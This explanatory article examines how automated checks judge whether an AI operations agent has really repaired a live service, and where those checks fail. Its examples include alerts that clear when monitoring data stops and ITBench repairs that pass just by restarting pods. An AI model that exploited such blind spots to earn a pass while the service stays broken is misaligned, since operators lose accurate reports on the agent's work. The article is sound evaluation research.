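# How automated checks decide whether an AI operations agent has finished, and how those checks fail

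## What counts as finished for an operations agent, and what is a validation oracle?

An operations agent is a program that uses a large language model to find and repair faults in a running computer service, such as an online shop or a social network. The agent reads measurements and logs and issues commands that change the system. A validation oracle, or check, is an automated procedure that inspects the system and reports whether the repair worked. Agents depend on these checks to know when to stop, and researchers depend on them to grade agents.

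*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent system of the same name and illustrates its work on a test copy of a social network. Users' posts fail with an error saying that "user mentions" could not be uploaded, because a wrong port number in the configuration sends requests for an internal service to a port where no program receives them. Suppose that an alert on failed requests fires and an agent corrects the number. The command's success shows only that the system accepted the new setting. Before the agent stops, a check has to establish whether posts now succeed and will still succeed in ten minutes.

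### Faults, failures and repairs without a diagnosis

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping such services running. Chen and colleagues divide it into four tasks: detecting a failure, localizing the failing component, analysing the root cause, and mitigation, which means acting to restore service. Only mitigation changes the system. An examiner can grade a diagnosis by comparing it with the known answer, but to grade a mitigation they have to check the service afterwards.

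The terms for what goes wrong come from research on dependable computing, where the standard source is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the underlying defect, here the wrong port number. It can lie dormant until a request activates it and produces an error, which is an abnormal condition inside the system, such as a refused connection. The error spreads from component to component and becomes a failure once users can see it, here when the post does not appear. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* adds that a failure causes new faults. A service that no longer answers is a fault in the environment of every service that depends on it. A check can examine any stage of this sequence, and it can pass at one stage while a problem remains at another.

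An agent can also break the chain without finding where it begins. Chen and colleagues note that an operator can move jobs from a faulty machine to a healthy one without knowing which part is defective, and can restart a program or revert the latest change without knowing the cause of the problem. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, similarly advises human engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the cause, for instance by diverting traffic away from a broken cluster.

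*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a live test environment with 90 operations problems, in which the agent first submits a diagnosis and then repairs the service. The repair succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of background disturbance. Some agents recovered from a wrong diagnosis because they matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work. Others saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Without disturbances, Stratus running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Checking the diagnosis is therefore not enough to determine whether the repair is finished.

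This makes the word "finished" ambiguous. Diverting traffic ends the failure but leaves the fault in place. That may be enough for an engineer on call at night, but it would not satisfy the check in SREGym, which requires both that the target fault is gone and that the system has returned to a healthy state.

### A little Kubernetes

The services in these test environments run on Kubernetes, a platform that distributes programs across many machines. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops, holds one or more containers. A deployment is a written declaration of how many copies of a pod should be running and with what settings. A controller, which is a continuously running program, compares the declaration with what is actually running and acts on any difference, such as by replacing a pod that fails. Chen and colleagues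 call this principle state reconciliation.

The controller makes it harder to decide when to stop, because it repairs some things automatically and reverses others. If an agent deletes a misbehaving pod, the controller builds a new one from the same declaration, including any wrong settings, and the new pod may look healthy for a while. To fix a wrong setting permanently, the agent has to change the declared state, and any pods that depend on the setting then need time to update. Restarting a deployment can free a stuck process but can't correct a wrong setting such as a port number. In the SREGym runs, about 40 percent of the changes Stratus made used the command that edits a declared object. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex more often used the restart command, which made up 29 to 40 percent of their changes.

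### Where the oracle comes from

The term "oracle" comes from software testing. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace it to a 1978 work by William Howden and define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A literature review, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), illustrates the difficulty of judging output with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester gives it 1900 and it returns "false". To judge that answer, the oracle needs information from outside the function establishing that 1900 was not a leap year, since century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

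Barr and colleagues give the idea an exact form. A test is a sequence $a$ of stimuli, meaning things done to the system, and observations of how it responds. An oracle $D$ assigns true or false to such a sequence, and for some sequences it may have no answer at all. The ground truth $G$ is an imaginary oracle that is always right. Two properties then describe how far $D$ can be trusted:

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

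A sound oracle passes only what is correct, and a complete oracle passes everything that is correct. Barr and colleagues add that, in general, no oracle can be both.

In operations, $a$ consists of the requests a check sends and the alerts and component states it reads, and $G(a)$ is true when the service is repaired. A check that is not sound produces false acceptances, where it passes although the service is still broken, and one that is not complete produces false rejections, where it fails although the service is repaired. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors "the miss" and "the false alarm". *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) calls a bad result that the oracle lets through a "false negative". That term is confusing for anyone who thinks of a pass as the positive outcome, and "acceptance"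 and "rejection" avoid this confusion.

Reducing either error, passing a broken service or failing a repaired one, tends to increase the other. Stratus combines three weak checks, on the alert, user requests and component health, and stops only if all three pass. It therefore accepts a broken service only when all three checks are wrong at once, but a single wrong check is enough to reject a repaired one. As an invented example, if each check independently passes a broken service 30 percent of the time and fails a repaired one 5 percent of the time, the combination passes a broken service 2.7 percent of the time ($0.3^3$) and fails a repaired one about 14 percent of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$). Real checks monitor the same system and will often err together, which makes both effects smaller.

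### Checks that steer and checks that grade

An in-loop check runs while the agent is still working, and its result determines whether the agent stops, continues or tries something else. Stratus, for example, runs its combined check after each series of actions and ends the repair if all three parts pass. If any part fails, Stratus can restore the earlier state and try a different plan, with up to nine retries.

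A final check grades the result after the agent declares that it has finished. In SREGym, submitting a repair triggers a check written for that problem. The check examines user requests, application processes and the state of the cluster.

The same procedure could serve as an in-loop check or a final check, but a mistaken in-loop verdict changes what happens to the service, whereas a mistaken final verdict changes a score. The wrong score does harm later, when somebody uses it to choose an agent or train a new one (Clark and colleagues name training as a next step for SREGym). The agent can also keep acting until an in-loop check passes, but it usually can't see the final check. Production systems normally have no such final check, so once the agent has stopped, the next evidence of whether it succeeded comes from customers or another alert.

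Setting the verdict of an in-loop check against the true state of the service gives four cases:

| | Service is repaired | Service is not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Correct acceptance: the agent stops, rightly | False acceptance: the agent stops too early (premature termination) |
| **Check fails** | False rejection: the agent carries on (missed termination) or undoes a good repair | Correct rejection: the agent carries on, rightly |

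The port incident can produce either error. Suppose the in-loop check tests only whether pods are running. A wrong port number might not crash anything, so the pods may have been running all along, and the check would pass no matter what the agent did. The agent could then edit the wrong service, get a pass and stop while posts are still failing.

If the check sends a test request immediately after the correct edit, before the change has taken effect everywhere, the request can fail. An agent with an undo mechanism then restores the recorded state, including the wrong port number, bringing back the fault it had just fixed. An agent without one keeps changing a service that already works or soon will. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that never stops can destabilize the system as well as waste computing resources.

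Agents can also stop at the wrong time even when no check is wrong, because they never ran one or ignored its result. SREGym ends any attempt that reaches 1,800 seconds.

### Formal definitions of the two stopping errors

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define both errors formally, as part of a list of ten ways in which agents fail. Their tool, AgentScope, turns the record of an agent's run into a graph whose nodes are the individual steps, and then tests the graph against a set of conditions. For premature termination the condition is

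$$iv_{premature} ::= \neg\, \text{goalMet}(output_{last},\ \text{endReq}(H))$$

Here $H$ is the whole history of the run, $\text{endReq}(H)$ extracts from it the requirements that the end result must meet, and $\text{goalMet}$ judges whether the agent's last output meets them. If it does not, the agent stopped too early. For the opposite error, which Bi and colleagues call "termination miss", the condition is

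$$iv_{termmiss} ::= \exists\, n_f \in N_{output} : |N_{post}| > 0 \,\wedge\, \text{continued}(n_f, N_{post})$$

This condition holds when the agent kept reasoning or calling tools in the steps $N_{post}$ after a step $n_f$ that delivered a final answer. A language model judges $\text{goalMet}$ and $\text{continued}$, so these judgements are no more reliable than that model. In tests on 303 runs with planted failures, AgentScope's predicted categories included the true one in 42 to 46 percent of cases.

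Both conditions concern the agent's output, which suits the web searches and coding tasks in those runs but fits operations poorly as the conditions stand. An agent that writes a complete, well-formed report claiming a successful repair could satisfy $\text{goalMet}$ while users still get errors. An agent that repairs the service in its third step and then tinkers for half an hour without delivering a final answer would not meet the second condition, although it clearly fits Bi and colleagues' looser description of continuing after the task is complete.

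In operations, completion has to be judged by the state of the service instead of by an output. Let $R(t)$ be true when the service is repaired at time $t$, and let $T$ be the time when the agent declares itself finished. Termination is premature if $R(T)$ is false. It is missed if $R$ has become true and stays true, but the agent keeps changing the system or runs out of time without declaring anything. Read-only steps after the repair should not count against the agent, because it needs them to find out that it can stop.

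Researchers have paid more attention to agents stopping too early than to agents stopping too late. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of agent exception drawn from a review of 55 studies. The list includes "Stopping Too Early" but has no entry for stopping too late.

### Why this is harder than checking a code repair

An agent that repairs code can check comparatively easily whether it has finished. It runs the project's tests, and the code does not change while they run. Even then, the tests check only some of the program's behavior. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours. A test that compares only the result will pass.

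A running service keeps changing while it is being checked. SREGym imitates this with disturbances unrelated to the target fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Clark and colleagues injected two kinds at random every five minutes, each for two minutes. A disturbance can make a good repair fail its check, and a bad repair can pass if the check runs during a quiet period. Disturbances can also mislead the agent about what it is repairing. Clark and colleagues saw all the agents fixate on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes only a disturbance. If an agent tries to repair a disturbance that would have ended by itself, the symptom will disappear whether or not the repair did anything.

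A repair may also take effect late or not at all. In one SREGym problem, a hotel booking application times out internal connections after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. Under a load of 3,000 requests per second, a short burst of processor stress makes requests time out and retry all at once. The retries then keep the system overloaded, so ending the processor stress does not restore the service. Because a reading taken just after a repair can wrongly indicate either success or failure, Clark and colleagues want a check that keeps observing until it can distinguish recovery from relapse.

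No test suite defines what "correct" means for a whole service. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* says a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes the system's function badly. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground truth for a software system, because engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

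In one SREGym case, the social network has two faults at once. A wrong port number makes user requests fail, and a scheduling error keeps a monitoring component, which users never see, from starting. Once an agent has corrected the port, a check that sends user requests will pass, but a check that requires every pod to be running will fail. Both results are accurate, and whether the agent may stop depends on which of them its operators meant by "repaired".

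## What do the common checks look at, and what does each miss?

Stratus requires its checks on component health, the alert and user requests all to pass, so it doesn't have to choose between these meanings of "repaired". Chen and colleagues call each check a weak oracle because it captures only part of the system's health. The component health check uses the platform's own records, the alert check uses stored measurements, and the user request check uses the service's replies. Each check misses any fault that doesn't show up in the data it uses.

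### Component health

A component health check queries Kubernetes for the state of each pod and each volume (storage that can outlast the pod using it). The check passes if it finds nothing in a bad state. Chen and colleagues print the record of a run on a hotel booking application whose databases could not start because a storage definition was missing. The check found 12 problems, including pods that were "Pending", meaning they had not started, and containers in "CrashLoopBackOff", meaning they kept crashing and Kubernetes was restarting them after longer and longer pauses.

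Kubernetes can detect on its own whether a process is running, but not whether the process can do its job. Operators can define probes to check that. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a probe is a diagnostic that the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, periodically runs on a container by executing code inside it or making a network request. A readiness probe tests whether the container can accept traffic. If it fails, Kubernetes stops routing requests to the pod. If a liveness probe fails repeatedly, Kubernetes restarts the container. A pod counts as ready only if all its containers and the machine they run on are ready.

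Kubernetes uses probes to decide where to send traffic and which containers to restart, but they are optional. Without a readiness probe, Kubernetes treats a running container as ready. When operators do define probes, the tests are often shallow. The Kubernetes documentation describes a common pattern in which the liveness and readiness probes call the same lightweight HTTP endpoint, and a program can answer that call without contacting its database. Operators have a good reason to keep the test shallow, because if every pod's readiness probe also tested a shared database, a database outage would take all the pods out of service, even for requests that do not need the database.

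Several kinds of broken service therefore pass. The wrong port number in the social network is in the routing settings and doesn't change any pod. A component can also have no pods, as in a problem from AIOpsLab, a live test environment on which Chen and colleagues evaluated Stratus, where a component of the social network has been scaled down to zero. A check that looks at existing pods finds no unhealthy ones there, and a check that compares the number of running pods with the declared number passes because both are zero.

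A check's result also depends on when it runs. In the hotel run, one listing showed three components in an error state, while three others were "Running" and ready although their databases had not started either. Those three had each restarted twice, most recently 22 to 26 seconds earlier, and had probably not yet failed again. A neighbouring component tried to reach its database for 12 seconds before it crashed, according to its log. A check that runs too early can also wrongly reject finished work, because a new pod may need time to load files, open connections and fill its caches before it becomes ready.

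### A service that runs the wrong program

Chen and colleagues illustrate the limits of checking component health with another AIOpsLab problem. The settings for one microservice, one of the small programs that make up the application, specify the wrong compiled program. The container still starts because that program can run, and all the pods look healthy, but the application does not work.

After Stratus's first attempt, the health check passed. The workload check then sent 117 requests in 10 seconds, and 115 of them failed. Because of these failures, Stratus investigated further, found the wrong binary and corrected the deployment. In the next round, the health check passed again and all 120 requests succeeded. Stratus reported the repair to the benchmark, which accepted it. The run took 51 steps and about 11 minutes.

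The health check returned the same result before and after the repair, so it could not show whether this fault was fixed. If Stratus had relied on it alone, the agent would have stopped after the first attempt, with 98 percent of requests failing. The example does not include the alert check, so it shows only how the workload check caught a fault that the health check missed.

A final check would have the same weakness. The simplest rule for grading a repair in an environment like AIOpsLab is that every service must be up. If "up" meant only that the pods are running, the wrong-binary problem would count as solved before the agent did anything. The hotel run, also from AIOpsLab, uses a stricter procedure. When the agent submits its solution, the procedure waits 15 seconds for changes to take effect, sends requests for 10 seconds, and rejects the submission if the system is "not in a valid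 state". The printed record does not make clear whether this procedure belongs to AIOpsLab or to Stratus, so it does not show how strictly AIOpsLab itself grades. Either way, the agent received the verdict and kept working, so in practice the procedure was an in-loop check.

### Alerts

An alert check tests whether an alert is still active. Alerts usually come from a monitoring system such as Prometheus, which collects measurements from running programs at regular intervals and evaluates rules on them. In an example rule from the Prometheus docs, the condition is that the five-minute mean of request latency (the time a request takes) exceeds 0.5 seconds. The alert is "pending" when the condition first holds and "fires" only after the condition has held for 10 minutes. An optional setting keeps the alert firing for 5 minutes after the condition last held.

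These delays spare engineers from alerts that repeatedly switch on and off, but they also make the alert slow to clear after a repair. Suppose traffic is steady and latency drops from 2 seconds to 0.1 seconds at the moment of repair. The five-minute mean still includes the slow requests from before, so it takes about four minutes to fall below 0.5 seconds. The extra firing time adds five more. An alert check would therefore reject a working service for about nine minutes.

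The delay can also hide a relapse. Once the alert has cleared, it can't fire again until its condition has held for another 10 minutes. If a repair helps just long enough to clear the alert and latency then climbs back, a check that looks only for a firing alert will pass throughout those 10 minutes. Counting a pending alert as a failure would catch the relapse, but brief disturbances would then cause more false rejections.

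A more serious weakness is that a Prometheus rule of this kind gives the same result for a healthy service as for one that has stopped reporting. The rule's condition filters measurements, returning those that exceed the threshold, and each one returned becomes an alert. If latency is 0.3 seconds, the filter returns nothing. It also returns nothing if there is no latency measurement because the program that supplied it has crashed. A contributor to the user discussion *what to do about flapping alerts?* accordingly describes an alert as "a presence/absence condition" that is not really true or false.

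The *missing data* guide for Grafana, a widely used monitoring tool, lists ordinary reasons that data can disappear, including crashed machines, temporary network failures, and pods that are routinely removed when a system shrinks to match demand. An agent can also cause the loss by deleting the failing deployment or changing a network setting that cuts off the monitoring. The measurements then stop and the alert clears. An alert on the number of failed requests also clears when customers can no longer reach the service, because no requests arrive.

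Monitoring products handle missing data differently. Sysdig's *Prometheus Alerts* states that its Prometheus-type alerts treat missing data as resolved, whereas its threshold alerts do not resolve when data stops. In Grafana, an alert whose measurements disappear keeps its last state for two evaluations and then returns to normal, according to a reply in the forum thread *Firing alerts get resolved with no data*. If Grafana evaluates the rule once a minute, the alert for a crashed program can clear within about two minutes of its last measurement.

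The five-minute extension in the Prometheus rule guards against short gaps in the data, but if the gap is longer, the alert still clears falsely, just later. An alert check for an agent should instead require a recent measurement below the threshold, and fail if there is none. That measurement must come from the service as a whole. When an agent rightly replaces a defective pod, the old pod never sends data again, so a check that waits for a good reading from that pod will never pass.

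Even with complete data, Stratus's alert check covers only the alert that reported the target failure. If a repair slows down another part of the system, a different alert may fire without changing the check's result. Chen and colleagues also warn that an agent may introduce a wrong setting or a loss of performance that triggers no alert for some time. ITBench, another test environment for operations agents, graded repairs mainly by the absence of immediate alerts, which an agent could often achieve by restarting pods.

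### User requests

A workload check tests the service from outside. Stratus's version sends simulated requests and reads the status code of each reply, a three-digit number that reports the outcome. Codes that begin with 4 or 5 mean an error, and the check passes if no reply has one. A wrong port, a wrong binary and missing storage can all produce error codes, so the check can detect a fault without being designed for it. But it misses problems that affect only requests it doesn't send, or that don't change what it measures about the replies.

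The most obvious gap is a type of request that the check never sends. AIOpsLab includes an online shop with separate problems for failures in the shopping cart, the payment service and the product catalogue. A workload that only loads product pages would pass even if the payment service were down and no customer could pay. In the hotel run, late in Stratus's first attempt, 54 of 117 test requests succeeded even though databases were still missing and containers kept crashing. If those 54 were all of one type, such as pages that need no database, a workload of only that type would have passed.

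The record of this test also shows that a check's output can be wrong. The list of problems that Stratus passed to its next attempt reported 117 failed requests, the figure from earlier tests, instead of 63. This did not change the verdict, because a single failure is enough for rejection.

Counting error codes can miss a complete outage, because a request that never receives a reply has no status code. If the tool that generates the requests breaks and sends none, the number of errors is also zero. The check has to confirm that it sent the intended number of requests and received a reply to each. It also needs a time limit. In one AIOpsLab problem, the shop's images load slowly, and an image that arrives after 20 seconds can still have a success code.

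Wrong content returned with a success code is harder to detect. The taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues separates failures that the system signals to its users, for example with an error code, from failures that it does not signal. A hotel search that cannot read its data but returns an empty list with a success code is an unsignalled failure. Programmers sometimes do this on purpose, so that a page still loads when a minor part of it, such as the recommendations, is unavailable. The status code is then a poor guide to whether that part has recovered.

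To catch such failures, the check must compare the result with the expected one. On the social network, it could publish a post that mentions a test user, fetch that user's timeline and look for the post. This would test the "user mentions" service, the database and the path back to the reader. Unlike a plain page load, this check writes data, so operators need test accounts and a way to remove the test data afterwards.

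A check that inspects content can still miss damaged stored data. Many services keep a cache, a fast temporary copy of recently used data, in front of the database. If the cache can answer a request, the request succeeds whatever state the database is in. In the hotel run, the cache for hotel profiles was running while the database behind it had not started. Similarly, reading a test post that the check has just written doesn't show whether posts from last year are intact.

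The missing-storage problem shows how a repair could lose data. The fault removed and reinstalled the application but left the old volumes behind. An agent might get the databases running by giving them new, empty volumes. The pods would start, and searches might return empty lists with success codes. On a production system, the customers' bookings would still be on the old volumes, where the application couldn't reach them. To detect this, a check would have to look up records that existed before the incident or compare the number of records with an earlier count.

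### When every check must pass

Requiring all three checks to pass helps when they miss different things. The table shows the expected verdicts for an invented hotel booking service. Its alert counts failed customer requests, and its workload check sends only searches and reads only status codes. The service is broken in every row, so every "pass" is a false acceptance.

| State of the service | Component health | Alert | Workload |
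|---|---|---|---|
| The search component runs the wrong program | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Payments return errors | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Searches return errors and monitoring data has stopped | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Searches return empty lists with a code for success | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Old bookings are missing from the new database | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Together, the three checks catch the wrong program, the failing payments and the failing searches. However often they run, they don't detect the empty lists or the missing bookings, because none of them examines content or stored records.

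Some invented numbers show how much such a shared blind spot matters. Suppose that the health check passes a broken service with probability 0.4, the alert check with probability 0.3 and the workload check with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all three pass it 2.4 percent of the time ($0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2$). Without independence, the three probabilities only set limits:

$$0 \le P(\text{all three pass} \mid \text{broken}) \le \min(0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.2) = 0.2.$$

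The combined miss rate reaches its upper limit of 20 percent if the other two checks catch none of the broken states that the workload check misses, and falls to zero if between them they catch all of those states.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose none of the checks can detect one in ten broken states, such as those with wrong content, and the checks err independently on the rest. To keep the same overall miss rates, the health, alert and workload checks must then miss about 33, 22 and 11 percent of the remaining states. All three checks together miss about 0.8 percent of those. With the undetectable tenth included, the combined checks accept 10.7 percent of broken states, more than four times the rate if all their errors were independent.

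If each check also rejects a repaired service 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, the three combined do so about 8.7 percent of the time ($1 - 0.97^3$). The figure would be 3 percent if all three checks always erred together and 9 percent if no two ever did.

The share of passes that are correct also depends on how often the agent's repairs work. Assume, again for illustration, that one attempt in five repairs the service, and that the combination of checks passes a repaired service 91.3 percent of the time. With independent checks, about 90 percent of passes would be correct. If the combination accepted 20 percent of broken states, only about 53 percent of passes would be correct, and nearly half of the agent's stops would be premature.

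Operators could instead let the agent stop when two of the three checks pass. With the same invented rates and independent errors, this would reduce false rejections from 8.7 to about 0.3 percent but raise false acceptances from 2.4 to about 21 percent. In the wrong-binary case, the health check passed while 115 of 117 requests failed, so under this rule the agent could have stopped the repair if the alert check had also passed, for instance because of missing data.

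Chen and colleagues do not report error rates for their three oracles, and the real figures will vary with the service and its faults. Even so, the arithmetic is a reason to choose checks that examine different things. In the mixed case, a fourth check that also ignored content could not bring false acceptances below 10 percent, however accurate it was otherwise. If it had the same 3 percent error rate as the others, it would also raise false rejections to about 11.5 percent. A check that looked up an old booking could catch some of the failures in that 10 percent, which the other checks cannot detect.

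## What happens when an agent retries until the checks pass?

Stratus retries up to nine times after a first attempt, so its checks could wrongly pass a broken service on any of up to ten attempts. A failed attempt can also leave changes behind that make the next one harder, so Stratus undoes them before trying again. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent never leaves the system worse than it found it. The proof depends on how "worse" is defined, and undoing changes doesn't prevent the checks from giving wrong verdicts.

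### One round of the loop

Stratus divides the work among four agents, which ordinary program code starts in a fixed order. The detection and diagnosis agents may only read from the system. The mitigation agent changes it, and the undo agent reverses those changes. A repair attempt goes as follows:

1. Stratus records the state of the system (the checkpoint).
2. The mitigation agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands, some of which may only read.
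3. Stratus compares the severity of the failure with its level at the checkpoint. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise the changes stay, or "commit".
4. Stratus runs the three checks and stops if all of them pass.
5. If a check fails, Stratus passes the list of remaining problems and a summary of the attempt to the mitigation agent, which tries a new plan.

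The first three steps form a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after running agents on AIOpsLab with limits between 3 and 30 steps. With GPT-4o, Stratus solved no problems with a limit of 3 steps and about 54 percent with a limit of 10, and no agent improved much beyond 15. Those limits applied to a whole run, and the test included diagnosis tasks, so it doesn't show how many commands are safe in one transaction.

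In the formal description, Stratus undoes a transaction only if severity has risen. In the printed record of the hotel booking run, however, Stratus instructed the undo agent to return the system to its initial faulty state after the checks failed, and the record contains no severity score. A false rejection can therefore remove a good repair even if the repair lowered the severity.

### The no-regression guarantee

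Chen and colleagues call their safety rule "transactional no-regression". They define the severity of a system state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers, for example about how many requests succeed) and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, but the paper gives no values for them. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 2, a system with three alerts, one violation and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 10. A complete outage, written $\bot$, has infinite severity.

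If $s_{pre}$ is the state at the checkpoint and $s_{post}$ the state after the last command, the transaction commits when

$$s_{post} \neq \bot \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s_{post}) \le \mu(s_{pre}).$$

Two of the paper's examples illustrate the rule. In one, the agent closes a machine to new work, removes the pods running on it and starts copies elsewhere. Severity rises from 12 to 18 while the pods are moving and then falls to 9, so the transaction commits. In the other, the agent stops a program, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus aborts the transaction and returns the system to a severity of 15.

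Let $b$ be the severity when the detection agent first observes the failure. The no-regression lemma states that $\mu(s) \le b$ for every state outside a transaction. It rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No transaction has more than a fixed number of commands.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at $b$, and reading from the system doesn't change it. A transaction that commits leaves severity no higher than before, and one that aborts restores it to its earlier value, so no step can take severity above $b$. The proof doesn't use the limit on commands, but that limit restricts how long the system can spend in the middle of a transaction.

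### Where the guarantee stops

The lemma limits how bad the system's state can be after each transaction, but not during it. The states inside a transaction are hidden only from Stratus's other agents, and customers still use the service while the agent is working on it. In the example with the faulty version, severity doubles before the undo agent acts, which affects anyone using the service during that time.

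It also covers only what the score counts. Severity can fall to zero even when a repair has made the hotel's old bookings inaccessible, and it can fall because monitoring data has stopped arriving. Since the score is a sum, an improvement in one place can offset damage in another. With the invented weights above, a change that ends one service-level violation but makes two machines unhealthy lowers severity by one point and commits.

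An agent can also commit useless changes, because the rule allows severity to stay the same. Chen and colleagues say severity decreases monotonically, but their rule only prevents it from increasing. An agent could edit a dozen settings unrelated to the fault, and every edit would stay as long as severity did not rise. Requiring severity to fall would prevent this, but it would also undo the first part of a repair that lowers severity only when complete.

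The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while the agents only read, but a live system can change on its own. Suppose the fault adds 10 points to severity and an unrelated disturbance adds 3. If the disturbance ends during a transaction that does 2 points of damage, severity falls from 13 to 12 and the transaction commits despite the damage. If the disturbance begins during a transaction that removes 2 points, severity rises from 10 to 11 and Stratus undoes an improvement.

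Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. Stratus saves each command that changes something, along with the earlier state of the object it changed, on a stack, and its undo agent reverses the newest command first. If an agent edits the same deployment twice, the undo agent reverses the second edit and then the first. Stratus blocks some commands that it could not reverse, such as deleting a namespace (a named section of the cluster), and replaces others. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

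This works for settings that Kubernetes stores, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for an application's own data or its dealings with outside systems. If a restarted payment service charges customers twice, for example, restoring its old settings does not refund them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

### What undo adds to retrying

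In the hotel run, a leftover from the first attempt would have blocked the second. The hotel's databases lacked six storage classes, which define how Kubernetes creates their volumes. The agent created one of the six but specified a program for creating Amazon cloud disks, which was wrong for this cluster. That entry cannot be changed in an existing storage class, so trying to correct it would have produced an error. The undo agent deleted the faulty storage class, and in the second attempt the mitigation agent created all six correctly.

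Undoing the changes did not remove the agent's mistaken ideas. The summary of the first attempt attributed the problem to Consul, the component the hotel's services use to find one another. In the second attempt, the agent inspected Consul, found it correctly configured and restarted it anyway. The restart remained part of the successful repair and did no visible harm, but a harmful change could have remained too if none of the checks covered its effects.

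At the end of the second attempt, three databases were still waiting to start and six other components were failing. Stratus then waited 300 seconds before testing, and all 117 requests succeeded. If Stratus had waited only 15 seconds, as it did in the first attempt, the checks would probably have rejected the second attempt too, and the undo agent would have deleted six correct storage classes.

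Chen and colleagues measured the effects of retrying and undoing by running Stratus on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab with one or both features removed. They released the results in May 2025 and used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison still isolates the effects of the two features.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
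|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| No retry | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did, and it took longer than the full version with undo. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system progressively harder to fix. With undo, more than 80 percent of problems needed at least one retry, and more than 30 percent needed five or more.

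The sample is so small that a single problem accounts for 7.7 percentage points. Results also varied with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The full version solved 69.2 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0, 51.3 percent at 0.2 and 33.3 percent at 0.8. Retrying with undo beat retrying without it by 46 points, which is more than any of these differences, so the benefit of undo on these problems is probably real. On ITBench, where restarting pods often cleared the alert, Stratus solved half the problems with or without undo.

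The experiment provides less evidence about wrong verdicts. Stratus spent about 22 to 35 minutes on each of the four problems it failed to solve, but less than four minutes on six of the nine it solved. The long runs suggest that the checks kept rejecting bad repairs until the retries ran out, though the paper does not report how each run ended. If so, the checks rarely accepted a bad repair, and retrying may not work as well with weaker checks.

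### How a check's errors add up

A simple model shows what weaker checks would do. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt repairs the service, $a$ the probability that the combined check passes a broken service, and $b$ the probability that it fails a repaired one. Assume that undo always restores the same starting state, that every attempt has the same $p$, and that the attempts and verdicts are independent of each other. After an attempt, the agent then

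- stops with the service repaired, with probability $p(1-b)$,
- stops with the service still broken, with probability $(1-p)a$, or
- tries again, with probability $r = pb + (1-p)(1-a)$.

To stop at attempt number $n$, the agent must first have tried again $n-1$ times. Its chance of stopping there is $r^{n-1}p(1-b)$ with a repaired service and $r^{n-1}(1-p)a$ with a broken one. The factor $r^{n-1}$ appears in both and cancels, so the share of stops that are true successes is

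$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

whatever the number of attempts. As an illustration, take $p = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$. If the check passes 5 percent of broken states, 83 percent of stops are true successes. If it passes 20 percent, only 54 percent are.

Retrying doesn't change this share, but it increases the number of stops. Over $N$ attempts, the chance of each kind of stop is its chance in a single attempt multiplied by $(1-r^N)/(1-r)$. The next table uses the same invented values to show the percentage of incidents that end in each way.

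| False acceptance rate $a$ | Attempts allowed | Stops, repaired | Stops, still broken | Never passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 81 |
| 0 | 10 | 88 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 77 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19 | 16 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 54 | 45 | 1 |

With a false acceptance rate of 0.2, nine retries nearly triple both the true successes and the premature stops. After a single attempt, 65 percent of incidents end with a failed check, so the operators know they still have a problem. After ten attempts, almost every incident ends with a pass, but 45 percent of all incidents end with a false pass. False acceptances also stop the agent before later attempts that would have succeeded. With a check that never passed a broken service, the agent would repair 88 percent of incidents within ten attempts instead of 54 percent.

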